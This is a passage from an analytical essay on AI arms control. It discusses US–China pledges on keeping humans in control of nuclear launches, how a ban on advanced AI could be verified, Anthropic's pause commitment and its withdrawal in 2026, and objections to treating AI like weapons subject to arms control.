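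The pledge may still last, because neither government has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The countries most willing to join the ban on biological weapons also had little use for the weapons they gave up. Keeping humans in control is harder for smaller military decisions. An officer defending a ship against many drones has more reason to hand control to a machine, because waiting for human approval could mean losing the ship. It is unclear whether Bessent's phrase "major military actions" covers that case.

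A ban on advanced AI without inspection would require much more of companies and governments. Companies expect large profits from better models, and governments want them for defence. The Soviet Union expanded its germ programme under an uninspected ban even though it already had nuclear weapons. A government that believed AI could decide the next war would have a stronger motive to cheat. The draft treaty's ban on dangerous research is especially vulnerable to cheating because a few scientists could work on a training method without using many chips. The institute therefore combines the ban with several kinds of verification, but none has yet been tested on finding a secret research group inside a major power.

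### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies have tried to restrain themselves without waiting for governments. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published comparable policies, which suggests the idea spread. However, each company could revise its own policy.

Anthropic's policy changed some of the company's behaviour. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and additional safeguards against helping people make biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability level at which the policy required them. It might have added some of these protections anyway, but the policy gave staff a threshold and a list of measures. Anthropic never announced that it had paused a training run because of the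 policy.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would not help if competitors continued. The new policy provided for more public reporting on risks, and for a delay if Anthropic considered itself the leader and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

Kaplan's reason was plausible, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. Since then, Anthropic had come to have more to lose by keeping the promise, as the market became more valuable and other companies caught up. Bush could withdraw tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 without waiting for Moscow because the United States still had thousands of strategic warheads. An AI company that stops training has no comparable reserve to protect its position. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements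 if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The new policy also complicates Daley's point about leaders. Anthropic's reasoning implies that a developer well ahead of its competitors can wait, whereas one in a close race cannot. A large lead may therefore make a temporary pause easier but sharing information with rivals less attractive. Whether a leader pauses depends on how dangerous it thinks its own model is.

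Company pledges can still be useful when they produce something outsiders can check. Critics can compare the claims in a published risk report with evidence, much as governments can ask about each other's voluntary declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. But the withdrawal is strong evidence against relying on a company to stop when its competitors have made no matching promise and the company can change its own rule.

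### Objections to the arms control comparison

Some American officials reject international control of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the dialogue with China but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). These objections would rule out an international inspectorate, but not necessarily a bilateral agreement in which each country kept control of its own companies.

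Other critics think AI is the wrong kind of technology for an arms control treaty. In 2018 the political scientist Michael Horowitz compared it to electricity and the combustion engine, which changed warfare without being weapons themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to stop the spread of AI would concentrate power and leave society dependent on restrictions that could easily fail. They would put more effort into resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

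This is a strong objection to limiting AI in general. It is weaker against a rule for the largest training runs or for the decision to launch nuclear weapons, since governments have regulated particular uses of other general technologies. Resilience also requires no agreement with a rival. During the switch to new cryptography in late 2026, for example, defenders could begin replacing vulnerable systems without learning how the attack worked or getting China to stop looking for one. Resilience helps less if a model is dangerous to its own developer, or if an attack arrives faster than defenders can respond.

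Daley uses the history of arms control to study inspection and political doubt, and warns against assuming that AI rivals are in the same strategic situation as the Cold War superpowers. The superpowers could accept limits partly because each could still destroy the other after being attacked. An AI competitor that expects a lasting monopoly has no such reason to accept equality. Better inspection equipment cannot give it one, although a serious accident or a rival's unexpected success might.
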